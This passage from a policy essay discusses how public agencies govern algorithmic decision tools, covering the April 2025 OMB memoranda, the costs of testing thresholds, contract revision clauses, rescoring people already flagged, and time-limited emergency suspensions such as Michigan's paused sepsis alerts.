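US federal agencies work under two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them, or else stop using them. The impact assessment must state the system's purpose, schedule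 reassessments and include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Monitoring should detect changes in the data and the context of use as well as in the software, so this model comes closest of the three to covering a change like the suspended payments.

The second memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directs agencies towards contract terms that allow continued testing and require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. Neither memorandum sets error limits or prescribes how an agency should revise its own limits. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices for a particular system. The memoranda don't bind states or cities, which run many of the systems that affect people most directly.

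### Cost, contracts and emergencies

Even small offices can afford much of this, because a computer can apply two criteria to the same stored scores in seconds. The main expense is finding out which claims were really wrong. Comparing precision at a higher threshold requires no extra investigations, since every claim it flags was already flagged at the lower one. Testing a lower threshold does, because the office has to check some claims that it would otherwise have paid. Offices that use the same product could share those costs. A tool that turns speech into text for internal notes needs much less checking, perhaps by one official who reviews a sample each year.

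Suppliers have a better objection, because one that agreed to 40% precision overall may have set its price accordingly, and 40% in each group is a harder target. EU procurement law generally allows a public body to change a contract without a new tender if the original documents contained "clear, precise and unequivocal review clauses" and the change doesn't alter the contract's overall nature. In the United States, a change far outside a federal contract's original scope can require a new competition. The revision procedure therefore has to be in the tender, where every bidder can price it. The contract should specify which measures can change, who decides, how the payment adjusts and when the supplier may leave. Some uncertainty will remain, but without a procedure the parties would have to negotiate one when they are already in dispute.

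The rules also need to cover people the system has already flagged. When the Department of Justice adopted PATTERN 1.3 with the new cut-points, it planned to rescore every prisoner and recalculate eligible prisoners' credits. If the benefit office raises its threshold for everyone, about half of the people it now flags would no longer qualify for an investigation. It could close the cases where investigators have found nothing so far and continue those where they have evidence of an error.

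A responsible manager should be able to suspend a system or change its threshold at once, because a fixed procedure could otherwise stop officials from using their judgement when they most need to. The University of Michigan, for example, paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because nurses were getting too many, and waiting for the January review would have been foolish. Any such change should expire after a short period, perhaps 30 days, unless the independent decision-maker confirms it.

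When managers pause a system, the pause needs an expiry date, just as a change that makes a criterion easier to meet does, because pausing can also cause harm. For example, fewer sepsis alerts reduce the load on overworked nurses but may delay treatment for a patient whom nobody else has noticed.
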